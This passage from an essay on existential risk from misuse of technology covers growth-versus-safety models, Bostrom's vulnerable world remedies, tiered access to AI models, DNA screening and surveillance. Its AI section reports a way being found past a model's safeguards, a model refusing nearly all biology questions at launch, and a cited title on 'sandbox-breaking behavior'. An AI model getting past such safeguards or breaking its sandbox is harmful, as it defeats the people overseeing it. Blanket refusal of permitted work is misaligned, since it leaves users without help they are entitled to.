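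This gain can take a long time to appear. Suppose the world must pass through three stages, with yearly risks of catastrophe of 0.1, 1 and 0.2 per cent, before it becomes safe. Its chance of survival is 52 per cent if each stage lasts 50 years and 72 per cent if each lasts 25. But after 40 years the faster world has been in the most dangerous stage for 15 years, and its cumulative risk of catastrophe is 16 per cent, against 4 per cent for the slower world. The faster world's cumulative risk becomes the lower of the two only after about 78 years. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could therefore reasonably prefer the slower path.

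In this model, stopping technological progress forever eventually leads to catastrophe, because the hazard rate stays constant. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the development of biotechnology again. Any disaster that left survivors could have the same effect if they rebuilt by developing the same technologies.

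If technology never becomes safe enough, catastrophe is certain. A temporary burst of progress can't change that, but a permanent change in the speed of progress can. In both examples that start at 1 per cent, the hazard rate could be 1 per cent divided by the level of technology. If that level grows by 2 per cent a year, humanity has a 61 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely, but if it rises by a fixed amount each year, catastrophe is certain. Where catastrophe is certain at any speed, going slowly may still delay it by centuries, which would matter a great deal to the people living then.

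### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason why later technology should be safer. It is modelled on the environmental Kuznets curve, the idea that pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to care more about clean air than about extra goods.

They imagine a planner who decides how much consumption society should give up for safety, perhaps by banning a risky process or paying for disease detection. If technology would allow consumption of *A* and society keeps a share *x* of it, people consume *Ax*, and the hazard rate is

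h = c A^α x^β,

where *c* is a constant. In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the level of technology then doubles the danger if policy stays the same, while halving *x* cuts the danger to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology and spent the whole gain on safety would consume as much as before and face half the risk.

At first the planner spends nothing on safety, because people are poor and value extra consumption highly. As they get richer, each further increase in consumption matters less and they have more to lose by dying. Eventually spending on safety does more good than spending on consumption, and the hazard rate starts to fall even though every new technology is dangerous in itself. The planner doesn't have to care much about the distant future for this to happen. Expecting faster growth also makes the future more valuable, which is a reason to spend more on safety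 today.

Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number γ. When γ is 1, doubling your consumption does you the same amount of good whether you are rich or poor, and when γ is higher, doubling it does you less good the richer you are. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics. With that value, the hazard rate in the long run halves each time consumption quadruples.

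Their simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In it, the hazard rate is 0.1 per cent today and peaks in about 25 years. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65 per cent, and leaping ten years ahead would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the numbers to match Stern's figure and others to make the graph clear, so these results are not a forecast.

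In this simulation, more than nine tenths of the cumulative risk from now on comes after the peak. The risk peaks at about 0.16 per cent a year, and in the long run it falls by only 0.4 per cent of its value each year.

### Getting there and being there

Researchers call the danger of being at a stage of technology "state risk" and the danger of reaching it "transition risk". Suppose each of ten future experiments has a 2 per cent chance of destroying the world. The chance of surviving all ten is 82 per cent whether they take ten years or a thousand, and only cancelling some of them would improve it. Bostrom's urn works like this if a black ball does its damage as soon as somebody draws it.

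Misuse is mostly a state risk, because a misuser gets another chance every year that many people have the means and nobody has a defence. Developing the means may also carry a transition risk, for example if an experiment goes wrong.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model transition risk by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. The cumulative risk from a given series of discoveries is then proportional to the speed raised to the power ζ − 1. If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the cumulative risk, as with the ten experiments. If experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, ζ is above 1 and faster progress adds risk. At a ζ of 2, going twice as fast doubles the cumulative risk.

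A planner who responds to the extra danger can weaken or even reverse this effect. This works best with safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as testing sewage for new diseases, and less well with protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself.

Where both kinds of risk exist, an intermediate speed may be safest. The table uses invented numbers, with a ζ of 2 for the transition risk and no change in policy.

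| Speed of progress | Cumulative state risk | Cumulative transition risk | Long-run survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the present speed | 0.8 | 0.05 | 43 per cent |
| Present speed | 0.4 | 0.1 | 61 per cent |
| Twice as fast | 0.2 | 0.2 | 67 per cent |
| Four times as fast | 0.1 | 0.4 | 61 per cent |
| Eight times as fast | 0.05 | 0.8 | 43 per cent |

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, revised December 2025) concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth improves both consumption and the chance of survival, so people do not have to choose between them. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, the safest rate may be finite but is above zero as long as there is any state risk, so never growing is safest only if the technology people already have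 is perfectly safe.

In the 2024 version, growth reduces risk largely because it leads society to strictly regulate dangerous technology sooner, so this is not an argument against regulation.

### Speeding up only the dangerous part

The case for speed assumes that everything affecting the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample. Suppose the hazard rate is *Ax*, where *A* is the level of dangerous technology and *x* is 1/(1 + *t*)², which falls as safety measures improve with time, however fast technology advances. If *A* grows as (1 + *t*)^*k* and *k* is less than 1, the cumulative risk is 1/(1 − *k*). When *k* is 0.5, the cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has a 14 per cent chance of surviving. If faster technological growth raises *k* to 1.5, the cumulative risk becomes infinite and the chance of survival falls to zero. Freezing the technology at its starting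 level would be safer than either, with a 37 per cent chance of survival.

Much real protection, such as vaccine trials, takes calendar time, and governments may need years to negotiate a treaty and train inspectors. The more the defence against misusers depends on such measures, the more closely the world resembles the counterexample.

Speeding up AI alone is different from speeding up all technologies. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article on the 2024 paper, concludes that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". The paper supports this only if AI brings forward defences about as much as new ways to attack.

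### Doubts about the time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that many civilisations invent technology that could destroy them, and that some learn to limit its use and "safely pass through the time of perils". The philosopher David Thorstad thinks humanity is probably not in such a period. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022), he points out that people usually think the risk is high because new technology has made destruction easier. Future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will keep rising, and anyone who expects it to fall needs a separate argument.

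The risk would also have to fall soon. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, humanity has a 64 per cent chance of surviving two centuries, an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten, and about one chance in 70,000 of surviving fifty. Thorstad focuses mainly on the value of reducing the risk. If the high risk lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.1 per cent a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth as much as 16 centuries of human life. If the high risk lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of one century.

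Sagan hoped that humanity would grow wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague, and shows how little some specific kinds of wisdom, such as unity and patience, might achieve. A country with 5 per cent of the world's people that cares only about its own citizens already has a twentieth of humanity's reason to prevent extinction. Uniting the world would therefore multiply its incentive by at most twenty, which he thinks is far too little. Governments could also become more patient, but voters are unlikely to accept one much more patient than they are.

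Settling other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid, but natural disasters are a small part of the risk. Thorstad cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts natural risk over the next century at one in 10,000 and total risk at one in six. A colony on Mars might not escape a plague that somebody deliberately carried there. Settlements many light years apart would have time to prepare, but they probably won't exist for millennia.

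Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils. He criticised Aschenbrenner's original 2020 version for treating consumption as the driver of risk, since bioterrorism and dangerous AI depend on technology. In the 2024 model, technology drives the risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers his criticism. Thorstad also doubts that money can always buy safety. A system for deflecting asteroids, for example, could be used to steer one towards the Earth.

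His most damaging objection is that nobody chooses the level of safety for the whole world. Every country benefits when one prevents a global catastrophe, so each has a reason to let others pay. A country with 5 per cent of the world's people receives only 5 per cent of the benefit of its own spending. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can reduce or even reverse the advantage of speed, but think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting.

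Thorstad mentions only in a footnote the argument that advanced AI might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks. Harris (2023) condensed a later version of the paper in *Summary*, and one reader replied that AI is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another reader, Wei Dai, argued that technology will eventually approach the limits of what is possible, after which no new invention could surprise people and they could build defences against every known threat.

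This is a good answer to the claim that risk must rise for ever, because it doesn't depend on human character improving. It fails if some weapon has no affordable defence, and Wei Dai put the chance of that at perhaps 20 per cent. It also leaves largely open how dangerous the transition would be.

### One planner and many misusers

A model in which a planner balances consumption against risk describes a government setting pollution limits reasonably well. It fits misuse less well, because a misuser ignores the limits. But the planner can still reduce the danger from misusers by buying defences that work without their cooperation, such as respirators and clean air, provided these are affordable.

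In the model, that condition is β > α. If α were 3 and β were still 2, doubling the level of technology would make the danger eight times as great, and spending the entire gain on safety would reduce it only to twice its original level. Humanity could then survive indefinitely only if consumption fell to zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as the destruction of civilisation by other means. They assume that β is greater because otherwise speed would make no difference to survival. But whether β exceeds α is much the same question as premise 5, whether defence can close the gap. The model shows what follows if it can, but can't settle the dispute about misuse.

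Defence also has to keep improving. Suppose new safeguards stop 99 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, but the number of people able to attack grows by 2 per cent a year. If each attacker remains as dangerous as before, the growth cancels the improvement in about 230 years. Any constant risk that no safeguard can remove, however small, also makes catastrophe certain eventually.

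The world also has more than one planner. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of AI, argued in the online discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that governments develop dangerous technology because they fear their rivals, however rich their own citizens become. A wealthy country that values its people's lives highly may conclude that it needs more weapons.

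The risk of misuse may depend most on the least careful government. If nineteen countries restrict a dangerous tool and the twentieth lets a company publish it, misusers everywhere can get it. Average spending on safety could then rise steadily without lowering the risk much. Growing wealth would help more if it were spent on defences that each country can install for itself, such as respirators, because another country's carelessness doesn't remove them.

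Actual spending on safety also seems well below what a sensible planner would choose. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an economic study of advanced AI, finds that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in safety, and that current efforts are insufficient. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or little more than one cent per person. They think this greatly understates the actual effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and any spending that also prevents smaller disasters.

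### A society that adapts

A society responds to danger through more than planners and budgets. Brown and Duguid (2001) argue in *Don't Count Society Out*, their reply to Joy, that technology and society shape each other, so nobody can predict the future by projecting trends in technology alone. They compare Joy with Thomas Malthus, the economist who expected population to outgrow the food supply. His figures implied that by 2000 the population would be 256 times as large, with only nine times as much food. Instead, the population grew about sixfold and food production kept up, because farming improved and families became smaller.

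Genetically modified food is a more recent example. Its spread looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, but within a few years protesters, regulators and shoppers had held it back in much of the world. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the maize got into other crops.

Public resistance worked there because the companies needed customers, which a misuser doesn't. The economist Matt Clancy, in *when technology goes bad*, thinks social pressures of this kind have prevented much of the worst that technology could do, but he worries that AI will disrupt them. An AI system might build something that human researchers would refuse to work on.

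Brown and Duguid's point about self-replication is more relevant to misuse. Nothing copies itself in isolation, so people can fight a replicator by changing its surroundings, as they did with germs through sanitation and handwashing. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently also destroys its own means of spreading. The networks that spread a threat can also spread the cure, as the internet does with computer viruses and the programs that remove them. These are sound reasons to expect many outbreaks to stop short of extinction, but an outbreak could still kill 15 per cent of humanity before people adapted.

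Brown and Duguid also recall that Americans founded many new institutions in the early twentieth century, after decades of upheaval from industry and migration. The nuclear age also produced new regulators and campaigns against the bomb. In both cases the institutions came after the technology, which would be too late if the first successful attack were a catastrophe. They accept that delay and caution can be useful when speed is part of the problem, which is close to the lesson of the counterexample.

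Their forecasts about computers have aged badly. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from building a machine with the language or learning abilities of a five-year-old. A critic who warns against extending a trend too far can also underestimate how far it will go. They did not expect society to adapt automatically, but hoped that people would act on warnings like Joy's and so prevent them from coming true.

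If Brown and Duguid's hopes are justified, the Friendly World Hypothesis may be close to the truth. Nielsen treats friendly and vulnerable worlds as two ends of a range. A world can become friendlier as its protections accumulate, as a city does when it gets fire engines and building codes. It can also become less friendly if people neglect those protections.

Nielsen believed in the friendly world for most of his life but now doubts it, because the science of the past hundred years has uncovered a great deal of destructive power that few people had suspected. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, said the atomic bomb "will never go off", even though he had taught physics and chemistry. Nielsen also admits that the question is very hard to test. Finding a cheap recipe for ruin would show that such recipes exist, but not that civilisation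 had been bound to reach one.

Even a vulnerable world may be able to survive its peak of danger if it develops the dangerous technology late and the defence against it soon afterwards. In a friendly world the peak is low, so getting past it quickly brings little benefit.

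## Ways to stop a single misuser and what they cost

Developing weapons late and defences against them early is one of several ways to lower the risk from misusers. The yearly risk is roughly the product of four numbers: how many people have the means, how often each one tries, what share of attempts go unstopped, and how likely an unstopped attempt is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose 10,000 people each make one attempt per million years on average, the police stop half the attempts, and one in ten of the rest is catastrophic. The risk is then 0.05 per cent a year, or about 5 per cent over a century. Halving all four numbers cuts the century's risk to about 0.3 per cent. Several mediocre remedies can therefore reduce the risk as much as one excellent remedy, provided they don't undermine each other.

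Bostrom lists four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world. The first is to restrict technological development, so that fewer people have the means to cause a catastrophe. The second is to narrow the wide range of human motives. The third is for states to build extremely effective preventive policing, which would stop more attempts. The fourth is to establish effective global governance, because a single state that refused to police its own citizens could let one of them start a worldwide plague. He expects only limited help from the first two. He includes protective inventions, which would reduce the harm per attempt, under the first way rather than listing them separately.

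### Holding back dangerous inventions

Giving up technological progress altogether looks hopeless to Bostrom. He counts ideas and ways of organising people as technology, so stopping technological progress would mean ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere. If that succeeded, he would regard the permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe.

Giving up a few especially dangerous lines of research is more reasonable. His example is a laser method of enriching uranium, which might need less energy and a smaller plant than existing methods. The method would weaken the main barrier to making nuclear weapons, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power could make up for that.

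Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. It can help even if every possible invention will eventually arrive. If a weapon would appear in 20 years and its defence in 30, with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in each year between, the total risk over those ten years would be almost 10 per cent. Delaying the weapon by four years and bringing the defence forward by four would cut that to 2 per cent.

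To do this, people need some idea of what an invention will do before they have it. Bostrom therefore modifies his urn so that the balls have textures that hint at their colour, and elastic bands connect some of them, so that pulling out one drags others along. These links may be the harder problem, because the same research often helps both attack and defence. For example, a program that finds software flaws for repair also finds them for attack. Bostrom also accepts that better timing cannot permanently protect against a weapon that keeps its advantage even when all technology is mature.

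Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related programme in 2023 called "d/acc". The "acc" is short for "accelerate", and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. Buterin wants faster progress on technologies that protect people without giving a central authority more power over them. Respirators and clean indoor air fit this description well, unlike universal surveillance.

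The market on its own supplies too little of this protection. Nielsen notes that Buterin stresses making the market reward protective technology, but thinks neither Buterin nor Bostrom has worked out how. Nielsen suggests, among other things, new financial instruments and taxes on technologies that harm bystanders, perhaps including an "AI danger tax". A tax is easier to set for harm that has already happened than for a catastrophe that may never come. Nielsen is also uneasy that responding to technology with more technology gives ever more power to the people who build it.

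In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković criticizes Bostrom for treating invention as almost random and then trying to police the results. He would rather have researchers first map possible technologies and their connections, to find the dangerous ones, Bostrom's "black balls", before anyone invents them. He compares this to the work of a car mechanic, who can't describe all of a car's thousands of parts but knows which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail. Forecasters already use expert surveys, patent analysis and computer models to rank technologies within single industries such as aerospace.

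Ćirković defends the possibility of a complete map by pointing out that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible, as when Auguste Comte said that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of. Such errors are a reason to try to make the map, but weak evidence that the attempt would succeed. A good map would also be dangerous, because it would show a misuser where to look, and anyone who had it could publish it. A coarse map that showed only which fields need extra caution would be safer but less useful.

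### Restricting access to AI models

Once a technology exists, its makers may still be able to control who uses it. In June 2026 Anthropic released one AI model under two names, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passed questions on some risky topics to a weaker model, and that Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards. Anthropic deployed Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

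The versions released in November follow the same plan. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organisations doing useful work in those fields can apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

Tiered access limits the most dangerous abilities to a much smaller group of vetted people, including defenders. It does little to stop a trusted insider. The government scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would probably have passed any such vetting.

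The safeguards on the public version have a mixed record. *Anthropic brings Mythos to the masses with Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that testers inside and outside the company spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal way past them. Yet within weeks of the release, the US government imposed export controls because someone had found a way past them. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when the models returned at the start of July, a new filter stopped that technique in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure can't predict how well the filter will stop new techniques. More generally, Bengio and colleagues found that developers had made safeguards harder to defeat but that attackers still succeeded at a high rate.

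A safeguard that sometimes fails can still be useful when the developer hosts the model. Someone who tries often enough will probably get past it, but the developer can notice the repeated attempts, close the account and fix the weakness for every user.

This protection also blocks harmless questions from ordinary users. At its launch, Fable 5 refused to answer almost all questions about biology itself (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In August Anthropic rewrote the rules its filters follow, which cut these refusals by about 85 per cent. People can now get help with laboratory results or symptoms, while work in fields such as virology and toxicology remains restricted. It is hard to block only harmful requests because useful research often looks dangerous. Making a live vaccine means growing the germ it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug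 captopril came from research on snake venom.

The filters have since become more precise. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before. If that is right, many of the earlier refusals did not protect anyone.

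Most of these precautions depend on developers' goodwill. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly left UK AISI out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models in 2025, and note that most such efforts are voluntary.

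Some governments have begun to require safety measures by law. In September 2025, California passed an act that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI also promise to track and report serious incidents, with full enforcement due from mid-2026. It is too early to tell whether these rules have made misuse less likely. Reporting mainly helps governments learn from small incidents, so it would do little good if the first serious incident were a catastrophe. The American export controls were more forceful, and they show that a government can act within weeks on a model its developer still controls.

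### What a delay is worth

Filters, vetting programmes and export controls on a hosted model cannot stop someone who downloads an open-weight model with the same ability. Once such a model is available, the restrictions mainly inconvenience honest users of the hosted model. The best open models are now only four to seven months behind the best hosted ones at software attacks.

A few measures still help after the weights are public. Bengio and colleagues point out that websites can take down dangerous versions, which puts off casual misusers but not people who already have a copy. Developers can also remove harmful material from the data before they train a model. One study found that this was ten times as effective as defences added after training at preventing people from retraining a model for harmful use, though it may also remove some useful knowledge. Stolen weights would cause the same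 problem as published ones. There was no confirmed theft as of December 2025, but AI data centres may not be able to keep out the best-equipped attackers.

Banning open-weight models would make it harder for researchers with little money to study AI, for people to adapt models to neglected languages, and for hospitals or companies to keep private data on their own computers. One compromise is to judge each release by its marginal risk, meaning how much danger it adds to what is already available. But small increases compound, so ten releases that each raise the risk by 5 per cent raise it by 63 per cent altogether.

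Delay is useful mainly if somebody uses the time to build protection. Suppose a hosted model gains a dangerous ability today, an open model will match it in six months, and protection will take a year to build. The world would be exposed for six months after the open model arrives. A nine-month lag would halve that exposure. If nobody were building protection, the extra three months would only postpone the danger.

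A lead of a few months helps defenders in software, because those with early access to Mythos can search for flaws before most attackers have anything comparable. Defences in biology take longer to put in place. In November 2026 the US government announced rules on buying synthetic DNA that it will phase in over 340 days. If open models trail hosted ones as closely in biology as they do in software attacks, they could match today's best hosted models before those rules fully apply.

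### Screening DNA orders

Those rules matter because an AI model can supply a plan but not the materials. Biologists often order custom DNA from companies, though some now make it with benchtop machines in their own labs. Screening means the seller checks who the customer is and whether the sequence could be dangerous. Buying DNA is one of the few steps where a biological attacker may need the cooperation of a stranger, who can refuse.

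*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, describes a new US policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it from approved suppliers, which must check both customers and orders. Until now, American sellers have screened voluntarily. The bioengineer Drew Endy called the change real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects it to make misuse harder, but notes that it covers only researchers with federal funding. He hopes companies will respond by screening all their customers. Such screening would matter most for lone attackers, who are unlikely to have federal funding.

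Congress could extend the screening requirement to everyone, and the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative says in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the text of such a law already exists. The law would not apply abroad, but Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may adopt screening to sell to American customers, which could spread the practice faster than a treaty would. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

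*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. More than 80 per cent of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of companies screened and 90 per cent of those did so successfully, a dangerous order sent to a random company would fail 72 per cent of the time. Someone who knew which companies were careless would succeed more often, so another target is to keep that information hard to find. Monrad and colleagues also want DNA to remain cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers.

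AI may also help the screeners. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* explains that Google DeepMind has shown it can put a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without spoiling their function. A DNA company could use such a mark to find out where an unfamiliar design came from. The method is still a proof of concept, and it couldn't trace designs from tools that don't add the mark.

No published study shows how many attacks screening has prevented, and Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence for most such measures. The drawbacks are clearer. Esvelt expects a lot of extra work for biosafety officers, and Endy doubts that the federal agency in charge will get enough money to do its job. Bostrom has suggested going further by leaving all DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers, so that nobody could buy their own machine. That would make checks much easier to enforce,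 but every biologist would depend on those providers.

### Fewer people willing

Instead of restricting tools, society could try to reduce the number of people who would misuse them. Bostrom thinks this would help little, because in the worst cases one willing person is enough to cause a catastrophe. He estimates that halving the number of such willing people (the "apocalyptic residual") would remove perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of the risk from technologies that make mass destruction easy.

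He reasons that such a technology might let an average person kill a million people, a billion or everyone, so the number of willing people needed for devastation could lie anywhere across several powers of ten. Halving the number of people who are willing lowers that number by only 0.3 of a power of ten. If the uncertainty covers six powers of ten, the chance that halving prevents devastation is 0.3/6, or 5 per cent. If it covers three, the chance is 10 per cent.

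This can be right even if, as in Sotos's formula, halving everyone's willingness halves the hazard rate. Suppose one successful attack is enough for a catastrophe. If ten would otherwise occur in a century on average, halving that number lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99.995 to 99.3 per cent. If the average is 0.1, halving it lowers the chance from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent. Changing motives is therefore quite valuable while mass destruction is still hard, but nearly useless once it has become easy. Bostrom accepts something similar for a technology's first years, when only certain specialists can use it and closer checks on applicants to the relevant laboratories could noticeably reduce the risk.

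Ćirković is more hopeful about deradicalisation. He suggests that totalitarianism, through its repressive regimes and ideologies, produces a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilisation. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a young scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Red Guards beat her father to death in front of her. She comes to despise humanity and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If Ćirković is right, opposing totalitarianism would also make a catastrophe less likely.

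The real cases give little support to Ćirković's idea. Aum Shinrikyo arose in democratic Japan, RISE in Chicago and ITS in Mexico, and Kaczynski was an American mathematician. The idea may still be right about people who have never had the means to act, but a novel isn't evidence of how common such people are.

He is more persuasive when he warns that heavy surveillance could slide into totalitarianism and radicalise more people, which would then seem to justify even more surveillance. How much this matters depends on how well the surveillance works. A system that stopped 99 per cent of attempts would reduce the danger unless it made attempts a hundred times as common, but one that stopped half would be useless if attempts doubled. A clumsy, incomplete surveillance state could therefore be repressive without reducing the danger.

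### Watching everyone

Bostrom turns to surveillance because each milder measure fails against some possible technology. Secrecy and controls on materials fail in his "easy nukes" story, and threats do not deter the "apocalyptic residual", people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. He concludes that only extremely effective preventive policing would protect generally against technologies that let individuals cause such destruction. If a single plague could kill billions, every state would need this policing, including those whose constitutions protect privacy.

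A system for stopping every misuser would have to be nearly perfect. If 8,000 people were willing and able to cause a catastrophe, a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all would require each person's chance of getting through to be no more than about one in 76,000.

Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software scans for suspicious activity and alerts a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send the police. The system would cost $140 per person per year, or about $1.1 trillion in total, which he puts at less than 1 per cent of world output. He thinks it might save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

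Wrongful accusations are a bigger drawback than the expense. A system that wrongly accused only one innocent person in 1,000 would accuse eight million people, or a thousand for every genuine plotter. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter, which would still mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

The most serious objection is that such power could itself cause a catastrophe. Governments have killed more people than terrorists have, often their own citizens. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward killed perhaps 30 million people, about 1 per cent of humanity at the time. A tyranny that controlled the whole world would have no rivals to restrain it, and its victims would have nowhere to flee. Bostrom acknowledges that a world government would be a single point of failure, and that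 one captured by a harmful ideology might never allow an alternative.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that misuse carried a 10 per cent chance of devastation this century and surveillance removed nine tenths of that risk. Surveillance would then make the world safer only if its own chance of causing a comparable disaster were below about 9 per cent. If misuse carried a 1 per cent chance, the limit would be about 0.9 per cent. Surveillance would also reduce privacy and freedom. Nobody knows any of these probabilities well, which is a strong reason not to build the Panopticon now.

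Waiting to build a surveillance system until it is needed is risky, because a dangerous discovery could spread within days and the system would take years to build. Bostrom considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, but concedes that any future tyrant could then use it. As safeguards, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone could use the system, and showing each official only the information needed. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a much worse one begun in a panic. He concludes that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason for surveillance in proportion to how probable the hypothesis is, but he doesn't claim that surveillance is desirable overall.

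Nielsen suspects that there are other solutions, but asks whether surveillance could be "provably beneficial". Such a system would detect and suppress catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. The guarantees would include mathematical proofs where possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He is somewhat encouraged that companies like Apple, which knows far more about him than East Germany's secret police knew about the average citizen, have done less harm than he would have expected in 2000. Most surveillance systems have also had little outside oversight, no competition, and no division of work among people with different motives, so he sees plenty of obvious improvements that nobody has tried.

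Nielsen poses this as a research question and doesn't offer a design. Apple is also a doubtful model, because it can't imprison anyone and its customers can leave. The hardest part would be making the guarantees bind a later government that wanted to remove them. Still, his proposal would give surveillance researchers a different goal. A system that monitored only a few dangerous materials might meet his standard long before one that monitored people.

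### Limiting the damage

The remaining option is to make a successful attack less harmful. Unlike the others, it does not require anyone to identify the attacker, read private messages or decide who deserves access to a tool. Bengio and colleagues call this building resilience, and their examples for biological attacks include early detection, contact tracing and stockpiles of medicines and equipment.

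A series of such measures can fail at a step that nobody thought about. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because damaged roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work. A stockpile of respirators could fail in the same way if nobody could deliver them to the people who keep the power on.

Spending on this is small and uneven. The UK's AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting society against AI risks, whereas private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes this will fund. Bengio and colleagues trace the shortfall to the same market weakness, which governments can correct with tax credits or by promising in advance to buy a product. For example, a promise to buy respirators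 would give manufacturers a reason to make them before anyone notices an outbreak.

王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University supports DNA screening but calls it only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals. These would save lives in a natural epidemic as well as a deliberate one, so the money would not be wasted even if no one ever attempted an attack.
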